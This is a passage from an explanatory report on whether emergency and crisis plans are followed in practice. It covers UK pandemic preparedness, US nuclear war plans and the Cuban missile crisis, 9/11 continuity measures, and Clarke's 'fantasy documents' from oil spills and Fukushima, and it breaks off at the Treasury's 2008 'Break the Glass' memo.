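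In autumn 2025 the government held Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in UK history. HEFMA's *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy* reports that every government department took part, along with the devolved governments and local emergency groups. This addresses one of Hallett's criticisms of Cygnus, which included only eight of 42 local groups.

The Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* replaced the 2011 document on March 25, 2026, six years after ministers had stopped following it. The government attached about £1 billion to the new strategy for vaccines and treatments, better surveillance and the ability to offer testing to the whole population, according to its announcement, *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*. Mass testing is what the UK most clearly lacked in 2020, so this funding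 may prove more important than anything in the strategy's text. The Faculty of Public Health's *FPH Policy Response to the DHSC Pandemic Preparedness Strategy (2026)* welcomed the strategy but asked for improvements, starting with leadership and decisions under uncertainty.

England has until 2030 to complete the improvements, and a pandemic could arrive before then. The department used early findings from Pegasus in the strategy but does not expect to publish the full report until winter 2026, about a year after the exercise. Hallett had asked for such reports within three months and, within six months, a plan that names who will carry out each action.

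## Have leaders followed nuclear war plans in a real crisis?

British ministers in 2020 could not have followed South Korea's plans because they lacked the tests and contact tracers. Nuclear planners, by contrast, always have bombers, missiles and crews ready. But in the United States only the president can order a nuclear attack, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2017). No leader of any country has ordered one since 1945, so the evidence comes from crises in which leaders came close to doing so and from parts of the plans that other people carried out.

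A nuclear war plan can also succeed without anyone using it, if fear of it prevents an attack. But if deterrence failed, the president would need an option he was willing to order.

### The first American war plan

In the 1950s, American commanders in different regions drew up their own lists of nuclear targets, which often overlapped. The Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962, or SIOP-62, replaced these lists in April 1961. Planners started with more than 80,000 possible targets, chose 3,729 installations and grouped them around 1,060 aiming points, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), the text of a briefing for President Kennedy. Burr's *The Creation of SIOP-62* (2004), a collection of declassified documents, reports that the targets included at least 130 cities in the Soviet Union, China and allied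 countries.

The planners wanted to be nearly certain of destroying each target. For the most important ones, they aimed for a 90% chance of severe damage, so they assigned several weapons to the same point. If each weapon had a 60% chance of success, for example, they would need three to pass 90% (1 − 0.4³ is about 94%). By their standards, a city like Nagasaki, which the United States had destroyed with one 22-kiloton weapon, needed three 80-kiloton weapons.

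SIOP-62 had 14 options, but they differed mainly in how long the forces had to prepare. Under Option 1, the forces would immediately launch 1,004 bombers and missiles carrying 1,685 weapons. Under Option 14, after at least 14 hours of preparation, they would launch 2,244 bombers and missiles carrying 3,267 weapons. Even Option 1 was an all-out attack, so a president who wanted a smaller war could not get one by choosing a lower-numbered option.

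The president could spare most targets in Eastern Europe and, in principle, whole categories of target, such as cities. But General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Kennedy on September 13, 1961, that the plan was "designed for execution as a whole" and that leaving out any part carried grave risks. Nobody could quickly rework it after the order. An attack that spared cities would still kill many millions, because many military targets were near cities and fallout would spread.

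Lemnitzer had a serious argument for this rigidity. After a surprise attack, commanders might have few working communications, and a long list of options could confuse them when they most needed simple orders. But the plan was also rigid about whom to attack, and the commandant of the Marine Corps objected that it treated all the communist countries on its list alike, whether or not they had joined the war. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) also gives estimates of 104 million deaths in China and 2.3 million in Poland.

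### Kennedy's reaction

The most likely cause of war in 1961 was a confrontation over West Berlin, a Western enclave inside communist East Germany. Carl Kaysen, an economist on the White House staff, thought SIOP-62 did not fit such a war. *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (Kaysen, 1961) describes a scenario in which Soviet forces have pushed back three Western divisions trying to reach the city. The next step in American planning could be an attack expected to kill 54% of the Soviet population. Kaysen asked of this step, "Will the President be ready to take it?"

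Kaysen sketched a smaller first strike, in which 41 bombers would fly in low and hit 88 aiming points at bomber bases and missile sites. He estimated it would kill between 500,000 and 1,000,000 Soviet citizens. It would have left the United States with forces in reserve, which might have deterred the Soviet Union from attacking American cities in return. But the strike depended on the bombers arriving undetected, and Kaysen admitted that some Soviet weapons might survive. A less deadly option could also make a president more willing to start a nuclear war.

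General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, drew on some of the same concerns to write questions for General Thomas Power, who ran both Strategic Air Command and the staff that had written the plan. Kennedy agreed to send them. Taylor's *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to Gen. Lemnitzer, September 19* includes a question, worded as if from the president, about whether he could stop the attack at any time if the enemy surrendered. In his covering note, Taylor wrote that one of the plan's alleged weaknesses was that the strikes would be difficult to stop.

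The record of the meeting with Power the next day, published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Volume VIII, National Security Policy*, contains no answer. At the meeting, Power advised that the United States should strike first if nuclear war was inevitable. Kennedy himself had not ruled out striking first. In July he had told the Joint Chiefs that the critical point was to be able to use nuclear weapons before the enemy did. He wanted to avoid nuclear war, but he also wanted more options for fighting one.

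The revised plan, SIOP-63, took effect on August 1, 1962. It had more options, but Burr reports that one insider later described them as "five choices for massive retaliation". Kennedy also had little direct access to the plan. Lemnitzer had told him he could not put it into effect without consulting the Defense Department, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. After a briefing in September, a month before the Cuban missile crisis, Lemnitzer suggested keeping the president's briefing book in the Joint Chiefs' war room, a few minutes from the White House.

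### The choices over Cuba

On October 16, 1962, Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile sites in Cuba. American forces already had plans for air strikes on Cuba and for an invasion. Kennedy gathered a group of advisers, later called ExComm, who spent most of a week debating what to do.

| Option | Main argument for it | Main argument against it |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy alone | No immediate risk of war | The missiles could become ready during the talks |
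| Naval blockade | Gives the Soviet Union time to back down | Leaves the missiles already in Cuba |
| Air strike | Could destroy most of the missiles | Might miss some, and would kill Soviet soldiers |
| Invasion | Would remove the missiles and the Cuban government | Risks a Soviet attack on Berlin or a wider war |

President Kennedy and many of his advisers at first leaned towards an air strike, and the Joint Chiefs continued to favour a large one. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor, while General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force compared a blockade to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich.

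The military's estimates weakened the case for a strike. On October 21, Kennedy heard that bombers could destroy at most about 90% of the known missiles. If there were 30, three would remain, each able to destroy an American city. An invasion could follow within seven days of the first air attack, according to Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, and that delay would give the Soviet Union time to respond.

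Kennedy chose the blockade and announced it on October 22. He called it a quarantine, because a blockade is legally an act of war, and limited it to offensive weapons so that food and fuel could still reach Cuba. He kept the air strike and the invasion in reserve. On October 28, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

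Kennedy chose the mildest of the prepared military options and made it milder. On October 1, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff (JCS) had told the Atlantic commander to be ready for a blockade, so the Navy had begun preparing before anyone found the missiles. Kennedy's national security adviser wrote in *Memorandum from McGeorge Bundy to President Kennedy, January 21* that each part of government had responded in its own way, "the JCS with plans for war" and the mission to the United Nations with plans for negotiation. Bundy thought it more important that they had all worked in support of the president's policy.

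The invasion plan also fitted the situation much worse than anyone in Washington knew. American intelligence analysts thought there were about 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, but there were about 42,000, with nearly 100 short-range nuclear weapons. If Kennedy had followed the plan, American troops might have faced nuclear attack on the beaches.

Kennedy also declined to carry out a response he had agreed to in advance. On October 23, he and his advisers decided that if a missile shot down an American reconnaissance plane over Cuba, bombers would attack the site that had fired it. Four days later, a missile shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson, but Kennedy held off on the attack. Historians later learned that Soviet officers in Cuba had fired without permission from Moscow, so retaliation would have punished Khrushchev for something he had not ordered.

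### What the armed forces did anyway

*Essence of Decision* (1971), by the political scientist Graham Allison, is the best-known account of how routines shaped the Cuban missile crisis. Allison argued that leaders can usually choose only among things their organisations already know how to do, and that those organisations then do them in their usual way. For example, Soviet crews laid out the missile sites much as they did at home, which helped American analysts recognise them.

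Allison also claimed that the Navy had kept its blockade line far from Cuba after Kennedy ordered it closer. Later research in naval records, including Joseph Bouchard's *Command in Crisis* (1991), found that the Navy had not defied the president. Civilian leaders had approved the distant line, which kept American ships away from aircraft based in Cuba. The political scientist David Welch argued in 1992 that leaders could override routines more easily than Allison's theory implied. Allison revised his book with the historian Philip Zelikow in 1999, after recordings of Kennedy's meetings became available.

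The recordings include a good example of such an override. On October 22, Kennedy was worried about the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, said that standing NATO policy under the European Defense Plan was to fire them after a Soviet strike. *61 Years Ago Today* quotes Kennedy asking what the plan was and Nitze replying that it "is nuclear war".

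Kennedy wanted the Joint Chiefs to tell the crews again not to fire without his permission. Nitze protested that the crews already knew their orders, but Kennedy insisted. General Taylor, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, sent the message within an hour, according to the History News Network. Kennedy could change the procedure only because he had asked about it.

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American military also followed several existing plans and procedures that nobody had asked about. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) describes how the Air Force fired a test missile from California on October 26, on a schedule made before the crisis, although crews had put nuclear warheads on other missiles at the same base. The next day, a U-2 on a routine flight to collect air samples strayed over Siberia. The American fighters that took off to protect it carried nuclear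 air-to-air missiles because their alert procedures required it.

The Navy also dropped small explosive charges to make Soviet submarines surface. Washington had told Moscow about these signals, but the submarine crews apparently never heard. One of the submarines carried a nuclear torpedo, and an officer on board later said that the captain had considered using it, though others dispute this. In each case, people were following ordinary procedures that suited peacetime or a general alert better than this crisis. Although Allison was wrong about the blockade line, these cases largely support his warning about the danger of routines that leaders don't know about.

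### Presidents and nuclear exercises

The armed forces practise nuclear war far more often than presidents do. The United States and the Soviet Union held more than 200 land-based nuclear exercises between 1950 and 1990, according to the Institute for Defense Analyses. But the National Security Archive (2024), a research group at George Washington University, found in declassified records that no president took part in a simulated missile attack until October 6, 1977.

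Jimmy Carter took part in the exercise by telephone. More than 20 people were on the line, and he did not know who most of them were. His deputy national security adviser remembered him asking how he could take advice from people he did not know. Carter also found the handbook of attack options too complicated. According to a White House staff paper, its writers had spent years guessing what a president would want and had produced it "without a single clue from the President". After the exercise exposed these problems, they simplified the handbook and the White House limited the number of people on the call.

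Carter's two predecessors had shown less interest. A general on the Joint Staff said that Richard Nixon avoided the subject and Gerald Ford was "hardly enthusiastic". Every president from Kennedy to Reagan received a briefing on the war plan, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*, but Reagan did not have his first full one until 13 months into his presidency. Before that, he had gone through a simulated missile attack conference in November 1981. In a larger exercise the following March, he watched some sessions while William Rogers, a former secretary of state, played the president.

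It is unclear whether any later president has done as much. The Joint Chiefs ordered participants to destroy their recordings of Carter's exercise, so the lack of evidence may partly reflect secrecy. Sharon Weiner, a former Pentagon and White House budget official, told Congress that a president in a real crisis may never have practised, because other presidents send delegates to the exercises (The Cipher Brief, *Can Congress Require the President to Be More Involved in Nuclear Drills*). The House Armed Services Committee responded by adding a requirement that presidents take part to its defence bill for fiscal 2022. It had also added one in 2020, according to the Exchange Monitor's *House NDAA Requires Presidential Participation in Nuke Command-and-Control Exercise* (2020).

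People who play the president in exercises may not behave as a real president would. A participant named Walrath told the Star Tribune that in his exercises, the stand-in always waited at least until missiles had hit the United States, and often ordered no retaliation at all. This is one man's memory of people who knew the attack was imaginary, but it suggests that a president's decision is much harder to predict than the actions of the crews who would carry it out.

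### Stanislav Petrov

Early on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when the system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Petrov's instructions were to pass on such warnings, but he told his superiors that the alarm was false. He reasoned that an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not trust the new satellite system. He was right. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for launches.

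Even when a warning system works well, most of its alarms can be false if real attacks are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a real attack on any given night is one in a million, and that the system detects every real attack but gives a false alarm on one night in a thousand. In a million nights there would be about 1,000 false alarms and one real attack, so any one alarm would have about a 0.1% chance of being real. Tension between the two countries was high in 1983, but even if the risk of attack were 100 times greater, that chance would rise only to about 9%.

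Petrov may have prevented a nuclear war, as people often say, but the evidence does not show that he did. He had no authority to launch missiles, his superiors could have checked the warning against ground radar, and much of the story comes from his own later interviews. Still, if he had reported the attack as real, Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to decide, so his judgement removed a serious danger.

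Petrov had relevant training and specific reasons to doubt the alarm, so his case does not show that officers should generally ignore procedures. If he had dismissed a real attack, his leaders would have lost most of their warning time. Kaysen had warned in 1961 that once American bombers had taken off, officials might refuse to accept that an alarm was false, because recalling the bombers would leave the country weaker for several hours.

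### Cold War plans on September 11

During the Cold War, the US government also made continuity-of-government plans, which were meant to keep a lawful president and a working administration in place after a nuclear attack. By 9:59 a.m. on September 11, 2001, hijackers had crashed airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon, and the White House had asked for these measures to begin. The crisis was very different from a nuclear war, but officials did not know whether more attacks were coming or whether the country's leaders were targets.

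The plans for protecting leaders worked fairly well. The Secret Service took Vice President Dick Cheney to a shelter under the White House, and helicopters carried congressional leaders to a secure site outside Washington. President George W. Bush flew to the headquarters of the nuclear forces in Nebraska, where he held a secure video meeting with his advisers. For months afterwards, senior officials took turns living in bunkers so that some would survive another attack.

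Communications worked much worse. The official 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that Bush's calls to Cheney from Air Force One kept cutting off and that he could not reach the defence secretary for a time. Shortly after 10:10, Cheney authorised fighters to shoot down hijacked planes, but the last one had already crashed at 10:03. Officers at the air defence centre for the north-east received the order but did not pass it to the pilots, because they were unsure how the pilots should carry it out.

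The Commission also found that the existing hijacking procedure was unsuited to the attacks. Planners had expected hijackers who would make demands and leave time for messages to go up and down the chain of command. Air traffic managers did some of the best work that morning, getting about 4,500 aircraft to land without ever having practised a nationwide shutdown. Like the Swedish water staff, they knew their jobs well enough to improvise.

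Bush and Cheney accepted the plans for other people more readily than those for themselves. Cheney stayed at the White House when the Secret Service wanted to move him farther away, and Bush returned to Washington that evening against its advice. They had good political reasons, since the public wanted to see the president in the capital, but having both men there weakened the protection the planners had intended.

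### Which steps should be automatic?

Subordinates usually carried out their parts of these plans. Warning crews raised alarms, fighters took off with the weapons on their checklists, and helicopters collected members of Congress. Leaders were much less predictable when a plan required them to choose. Kennedy narrowed one plan, kept two in reserve and set aside a response he had agreed to four days earlier. Routines that begin automatically are therefore likely to be used, and the bigger danger is that people will follow them when they do not fit the situation.

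In the model from the start of this report, using a plan despite that danger does more good than harm only when f, the plan's chance of fitting the crisis, is above h/(g + h). That threshold was one in six for the blackout plan. If launching missiles on a false alarm does 100 times as much harm as launching them on a true alarm does good, the chance that the alarm is real must exceed 99%, far above the figures in the Petrov example. A few officials sent to a bunker by mistake lose only a day, so planners can safely make that step automatic.

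Planners have one strong argument for making nuclear retaliation automatic as well. An enemy who expects the president to hesitate may be more willing to attack, so a guaranteed response could prevent a war. But the guarantee would only deter an enemy who believed it, and a single false alarm could start the war it was meant to prevent.

A choice can also become automatic without the president knowing. By Reagan's time, presidential guidance called for an option to spare certain targets, such as capital cities, and for a real decision about whether to launch before enemy missiles landed. The National Security Archive found that military leaders had dropped the option to spare those targets and that launching under attack had become "virtually automatic". The secrecy around the war plan made this hard for civilian officials to notice.

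## Are some plans written to reassure the public and not to be used?

The American armed forces had the bombers, missiles and crews to carry out their nuclear war plans, but other organisations have promised things that nobody knew how to do. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), Clarke studied such promises in plans for huge oil spills, reactor meltdowns and nuclear war. He calls these plans "fantasy documents" and argues that when an organisation has no experience of a disaster, its plan has no real chance of working and serves instead as a symbol of control, order and stability.

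The phrase "fantasy documents" came from a research trip to Alaska in 1989. In *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, Clarke recalls discovering that the small oil port of Valdez had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. In Anchorage, he told a former oil worker that the plans he had been studying "read like fantasy documents".

### Telling a fantasy from a working plan

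Clarke mainly judges a plan by whether its promises rest on experience of similar events. An airline's checklist for an engine fire meets this standard because pilots have dealt with many engine fires. In a May 2010 interview with Grist, Clarke praised the planning of airlines and the chemical industry. He noted that pilots can report risky situations anonymously, which lets airlines keep learning without crashes.

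Planners who lack experience with one kind of disaster often base their plans on a more familiar kind. Guillén (2001), in a review of Clarke's book, gives the example of electricity companies. They often restore power after storms but rarely face a reactor accident, so they based their plans for reactor accidents on the ones that had worked for storms.

All-hazards planners also rely on similarities between disasters, which are real for some tasks. A list of phone numbers is as useful in a meltdown as in a storm, but a bus driver who will drive through floodwater may refuse to drive towards radiation. So it makes sense to apply Clarke's test to each task rather than to the whole document.

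### The Exxon Valdez

On March 24, 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 260,000 barrels of oil. At least five contingency plans applied. Clarke (1989), in *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill*, concentrates on the one by Alyeska, the oil companies' pipeline consortium, which had promised to respond first. Alyeska had described a spill of 200,000 barrels, close to the size of the actual one.

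| | Alyeska's scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | 5 knots | Calm for two days, then up to 70 miles per hour |
| Floating barriers (booms) | On site within 5 hours | Around the ship after about 35 hours |
| Chemicals to disperse the oil | No estimate of the time needed | 4,000 gallons on hand, nearly 500,000 needed |
| Oil recovered | 65% | About 14%, by a later government estimate |

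Alyeska had also described a spill of 4,000 barrels and expected 2.5% of the oil to escape recovery and disperse naturally. For a spill 50 times larger, it expected only 5% to remain in the environment. Clarke thinks the planners took assumptions from small spills in sheltered water, where crews can succeed, and applied them almost unchanged to a large one.

Some people in Alaska told Clarke that the strategy was sound but the companies had carried it out badly, pointing out that the water was "as calm as glass" for the first two days. Clarke replies that there was far too little dispersant, and he doubts that any amount of boom could have held so much oil. He is clearly right about the dispersant, and the calm water also supports his case, because Alyeska had the good weather it had assumed and still could not do what it had promised.

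Fishing crews had more success with a smaller task, protecting the salmon hatchery at Sawmill Bay. Alyeska had promised in its small-spill scenario to do this within six hours, but for days no major organisation put booms around the hatchery. The crews pooled their money, bought boom from as far away as Japan and Europe, and saved the bay.

Clarke thinks greed only partly explains Alyeska's plan, even though realistic preparation is expensive. State regulators insisted that the plan include a large spill, over Alyeska's strong objections, but then accepted two pages that began by calling such a spill "highly unlikely". They did not check whether Alyeska had the equipment to clean one up, and they had developed no response plan of their own.

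### Evacuating Long Island and delivering mail after a nuclear war

The Long Island Lighting Company finished building the Shoreham nuclear plant, about 60 miles east of Manhattan, in the mid-1980s. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, federal regulators would not let a new plant run at full power without an emergency plan for the surrounding ten miles. Suffolk County decided in 1983 that a safe evacuation was impossible and refused to take part in the planning. The company then wrote a plan in which its own employees, including meter readers, would direct traffic.

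Critics doubted that people would wait their turn to leave. At Three Mile Island, the governor had advised only the few thousand pregnant women and young children near the plant to leave, but about 144,000 people did. Long Island is narrow, and most people driving off it have to go through New York City.

In a 1996 article, Clarke and Perrow used the Shoreham plant to argue that organisations write such plans to justify increasingly complex systems, to themselves as well as to others. Perrow, a sociologist who studied accidents, had already taken a side on the plant. *Charles Perrow CV* lists consulting and testimony in 1986 to help the county oppose its opening.

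Clarke also questions whether emergency workers would stay at their posts or go home to protect their families. Disaster researchers have generally found that they stay. *The influence of belief in disaster myths on first responders' decision-making* (2026), a review of research, warns that false beliefs about public behaviour get into response plans. Critics of plans can hold false beliefs too. But most of the evidence that workers stay comes from natural disasters, and applying it to a reactor accident is the kind of extrapolation Clarke criticises.

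The company used the Shoreham plan to seek a licence, but agreed in 1989 to give up the plant. Nobody ever had to carry out the plan, so the case doesn't show how an evacuation would have gone.

Plans for recovery after nuclear war are also untested. Guillén describes a US Postal Service plan that set out lines of command, replacements for dead managers and the available transport. In the early 1980s, members of Congress asked who would be left to send or receive letters and payments. The plan would have been absurd after an exchange of thousands of weapons. But a list of who replaces whom could be useful after a single explosion in Washington or an earthquake.

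### Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and left BP's Macondo well leaking a mile below the surface of the Gulf of Mexico. BP's spill plan for the Gulf, almost 600 pages long, listed walruses among the wildlife at risk, although none live there, and named a wildlife expert who had died in 2005. Members of Congress found walruses in three other oil companies' plans. These mistakes look more like careless copying than deliberate reassurance, but they suggest that neither the companies nor the regulators expected anyone to use the plans.

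The recovery figures were a more serious problem. BP said its contractors could collect nearly 500,000 barrels of oil a day, about eight times the well's peak flow. Skimmers, the boats and machines that collect oil from the surface, recovered about 3% of the 4.9 million barrels that came out, or roughly 1,700 barrels a day over the 87 days of the leak.

BP's figure came from a formula in federal rules, under which companies counted 20% of the amount a skimmer's machinery could handle in 24 hours. The formula did not account for whether the skimmer could find thick enough oil or work in high waves, so regulators had helped to produce the unrealistic number.

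BP had written at length about spilled oil but much less about how to stop a leak. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama set up to investigate, BP's exploration plan for the area named only one way to do it. This was a relief well, a second well drilled to plug the first, which would take months.

Engineers built new equipment during the crisis and capped the well on July 15, before any relief well reached it. Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010) summarises a Commission staff paper as finding industry and government "completely unprepared" before the blowout and truly impressive afterwards. This illustrates Eriksson and McConnell's point that poor planning need not doom a response. But the improvisation took time, and at an average of about 56,000 barrels a day, the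 well released one and a half times as much oil each extra week as the entire Exxon Valdez spill.

During the leak, Clarke predicted that BP would recover less than 20% of the oil, a rate he said no response on open water had ever reached. He was right about the oil that entered the sea, since skimming and burning removed only about a tenth of it. BP also captured about 17% of the total directly from the well, which brings the overall figure to roughly 25%. BP got its best results from equipment at the well, which it had barely planned for.

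### Fukushima

Japan built its system for reactor emergencies partly in response to a 1999 accident at a nuclear fuel plant in Tokaimura. The accident killed two workers, and officials evacuated about 160 people living nearby. A new law then set up emergency centres near nuclear plants, where national and local officials would meet, share information and prepare evacuation orders.

An earthquake and tsunami on March 11, 2011 cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament reported in 2012 that the emergency centre, about 5 kilometres from the plant, hardly functioned. The earthquake had damaged communications and roads, which kept many officials from reaching it. The building also lacked air filters to keep out radioactive material. Another ministry had pointed this out to the nuclear regulator in 2009,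 but the regulator had not fixed it. Staff abandoned the centre on March 15.

SPEEDI, the radiation-forecast system, also failed. It was meant to predict where radioactive material would travel, using data from the plant on how much was escaping, but the loss of power cut off those data. Officials could still calculate the likely direction of the plume by assuming a standard release, but they did not publish the results until March 23. By then, some residents of the town of Namie had fled north-west into an area with high radiation.

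The Diet commission concluded that SPEEDI was not accurate enough to guide the first evacuations. A separate government inquiry thought that even a rough direction would have helped people choose a route. The inquiry's view seems more persuasive for families who were leaving anyway, since they had to choose some direction. Without release data, though, the forecast was much weaker evidence of how far people needed to go.

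Prime Minister Naoto Kan and a small group of ministers and advisers decided on evacuation zones outside the planned structure. They expanded the zone from 3 kilometres to 10 and then 20 within a day, and some residents had to move several times. The Diet commission criticised Kan for flying to the plant and dealing directly with its operator, which confused the chain of command. The local centre was out of action, so somebody in Tokyo had to make the evacuation decisions, and departing from the plan for those was probably unavoidable. But that didn't justify Kan's involvement in the work at the plant.

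Fukushima supports Clarke's thesis. Officials had based their plans for a large accident on a small, brief one, as Alyeska had done for oil spills. They had also put reassuring the public ahead of preparing for an accident. In 2006, Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission began working to adopt international standards for emergency zones, which would have required more thorough preparation for a severe accident. The regulator objected, partly because the change might make residents anxious about nuclear power.

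### How a paper plan does harm

A plan that nobody can carry out may be worse than no plan, because it can make an organisation less vigilant and less willing to learn. Clarke argues this towards the end of his book, but Guillén notes that in other parts these "fantasy documents" seem to have no effect on how organisations work. Guillén suspects that the later view is correct but wanted better evidence for it. Prevention can also suffer when people believe there is a good plan for dealing with failure.

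The harm is clearest when a plan helps win permission for something dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an oil terminal brings a region $10 million a year and has a 1% chance each year of a spill that would do $2 billion of damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year, so the region should refuse. The company then presents a plan to recover 65% of the oil. If damage falls in proportion, the expected damage drops to $7 million a year, and the region approves the terminal. But if the company would recover only 14%, the expected damage is $17.2 million a year, which is more than the terminal brings in, so the region should have refused.

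In this example, the harm begins as soon as the plan is approved, even if no spill ever happens. It also depends on the regulator believing the company or choosing to act as if it did. Clarke told Grist that he once spoke about fantasy documents at a conference of regulators and industry staff. Afterwards, a man quietly admitted that Clarke might well be right, but said people in the field had to keep pretending they could respond.

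A paper plan can also replace spending on equipment and people. In the early 1980s, Alyeska replaced its specialist spill team with workers who had other main duties. The National Commission found that in the 20 years after the Exxon Valdez spill, Congress never provided half the money it had authorised for research on spill response, and large oil companies spent very little of their own. Responders to the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010 used the same kinds of booms, skimmers and dispersants as in 1989. Inventors produced several promising tools within months of the start of the 2010 spill.

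This is consistent with Clarke's argument but doesn't prove it. Companies might have neglected research even if nobody had required them to write plans, because large spills are rare and much of the damage falls on other people.

### Reports that reassure after the disaster

Birkland's *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* (2009) extends Clarke's idea to the reports that governments write after disasters. He argues that these "lessons learned" documents often have little to do with the real causes and solutions. Officials produce them to show that somebody has done something. People generally ignore the reports after publication because it is hard to test whether anyone has learned.

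The unfinished lessons from Britain's pandemic exercises fit this description, though they came from exercises and not from disasters. The evidence from oil spills is mixed. After the Exxon Valdez spill, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which phased in double hulls for tankers. Terry Garcia, a member of the National Commission, told National Geographic that the industry's efforts on tanker safety had paid off, but that its ability to respond to spills remained "primitive". In 2012, former Commission members graded progress on their recommendations and gave the Obama administration a B, the industry a C+ and Congress a D.

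The people who gave those grades wanted their report to matter, but the grades still suggest that Birkland is too pessimistic about testing. Anyone can check whether an organisation has bought the equipment or changed the rule that a report recommended, even though it is hard to measure whether the organisation has learned.

### Do critics pick only the failures?

Clarke chose cases in which planning looked absurd or had just failed, so they cannot show how common fantasy documents are. That would require a sample of plans not chosen for their flaws, which is missing. Guillén reports that Clarke also discusses disasters that realistic planning made less severe.

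*Policy implementation challenges and the ritualization of public health emergency plans* reports a survey of urban communities in Jiangsu, China, in which 67% of 1,485 respondents considered their community's plan unfeasible. The researchers also read 65 plans and found that 27 were highly similar and ignored local conditions such as emergency supplies. Yet 60% of respondents said their plan was updated regularly, which is a reason to doubt that expiry dates alone would produce better plans. The survey measures opinion in only one province, and a plan can be poor even if it was written to be used, but the results suggest that the problem extends beyond a few famous cases.

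Unlike hindsight, Clarke's test is something inspectors can apply before a disaster. In 1988, an inspector could have checked how much dispersant was stored at Valdez and asked whether any crew had ever recovered half of a large spill at sea.

Plans reassure organisations, policymakers and the public, as Brown and Eriksson note, but even a plan written for show can help people work together. In December 1982, a tank exploded at a chemical works in St Charles Parish, Louisiana. Officials drew on a new evacuation plan, written for accidents at the Waterford nuclear plant, and about 17,000 people left.

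Clarke partly agrees, since he calls some sections of the Alaskan plans fine models of preparation. But a plan coordinates only the people who know about it. In the Gulf in 2010, state and local politicians did not know their local spill plans and expected to lead, as they did after hurricanes. The National Commission found that they set up competing structures, which made the response less efficient. Louisiana also persuaded the federal government to approve an expensive chain of sand barriers. Workers had finished only about 6% of it when the well was capped, and even by the highest estimate it trapped little more than 1,000 barrels of oil.

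### Drills since these disasters

Regulators can require a company to show that its plan works. The Shoreham company held a full exercise in February 1986, and a licensing board later ruled that it had exposed fundamental flaws in the plan. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had meanwhile changed its rules so that a company could assume state and local officials would help in a real emergency. This let the commission get round the problem and grant the full-power licence in April 1989, when the deal to close the plant was already in place.

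American reactor sites must now hold a major exercise with state and local authorities every two years. In 2011, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required more variety in the scenarios, including some with little or no release of radiation, because staff had learned what to expect. Japan's drills before Fukushima were also too predictable. The Diet commission found that they had become a formality and did not prepare anyone for a severe accident.

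Rules for oil in Prince William Sound changed more than those for other American waters. Alaska requires operators of the largest tankers to plan to contain or clean up 300,000 barrels, more than the Exxon Valdez spilled, within 72 hours. Tugs escort loaded tankers, and fishing crews train for spills every year. Congress also required a citizens' council for the Sound, and the council sends observers to drills. These measures address two of the failures of 1989, because the equipment is nearby and some of the people checking the plan would suffer from a spill. Crews still might not recover most of the oil in a storm.

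Offshore operators in the Gulf of Mexico have to show that they have access to equipment for capping a leaking well. In July 2012, federal regulators had Shell test the equipment by lowering a cap to the seabed in nearly 7,000 feet of water. A test like that is much better evidence that a plan would work than a capacity figure is, although the crew did not have to work above a real blowout.

Japan's new nuclear regulator, created in 2012, decided in 2014 not to base evacuations on SPEEDI's forecasts. People within about 5 kilometres of a plant now leave when conditions there reach a set danger level, and measured radiation determines who else should move. These triggers should still work if nobody can estimate how much radioactive material is escaping.

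In Japan, local governments within 30 kilometres of a nuclear plant must write evacuation plans, but the national regulator does not have to approve those plans before a reactor restarts. In March 2021, a court in Mito barred the Tokai No. 2 reactor from operating because plans for the surrounding area were inadequate. More than 900,000 people lived within 30 kilometres of the reactor, and only five of the 14 municipalities in that area had finished a plan. The operator appealed the ruling.

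## When have prepared plans been used in financial crises and after terrorist attacks?

Financial crises are a fairly good test of whether leaders use a plan, because missing equipment is rarely the reason they don't. In a banking crisis, a government mainly needs money and the legal power to spend it, and it can act within hours once it has both. By contrast, no company has the equipment to recover most of a large oil spill at sea.

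### The Treasury's memo of April 2008

In March 2008 the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed, and the US central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), financed its sale to J.P. Morgan. Treasury officials decided they needed a plan in case things got worse. Two of them, Phillip Swagel and Neel Kashkari, wrote a memo and revised it more than a dozen times. They called the memo "Break the Glass", after the glass over a fire alarm. In April they and the treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, took it to the Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, according to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*.

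Swagel (2009), in *The Financial Crisis*, lists the memo's four options:

- buy the mortgage-related assets that banks could no longer sell
- insure those assets
- buy stakes in the banks
- refinance risky mortgages into loans with a government guarantee

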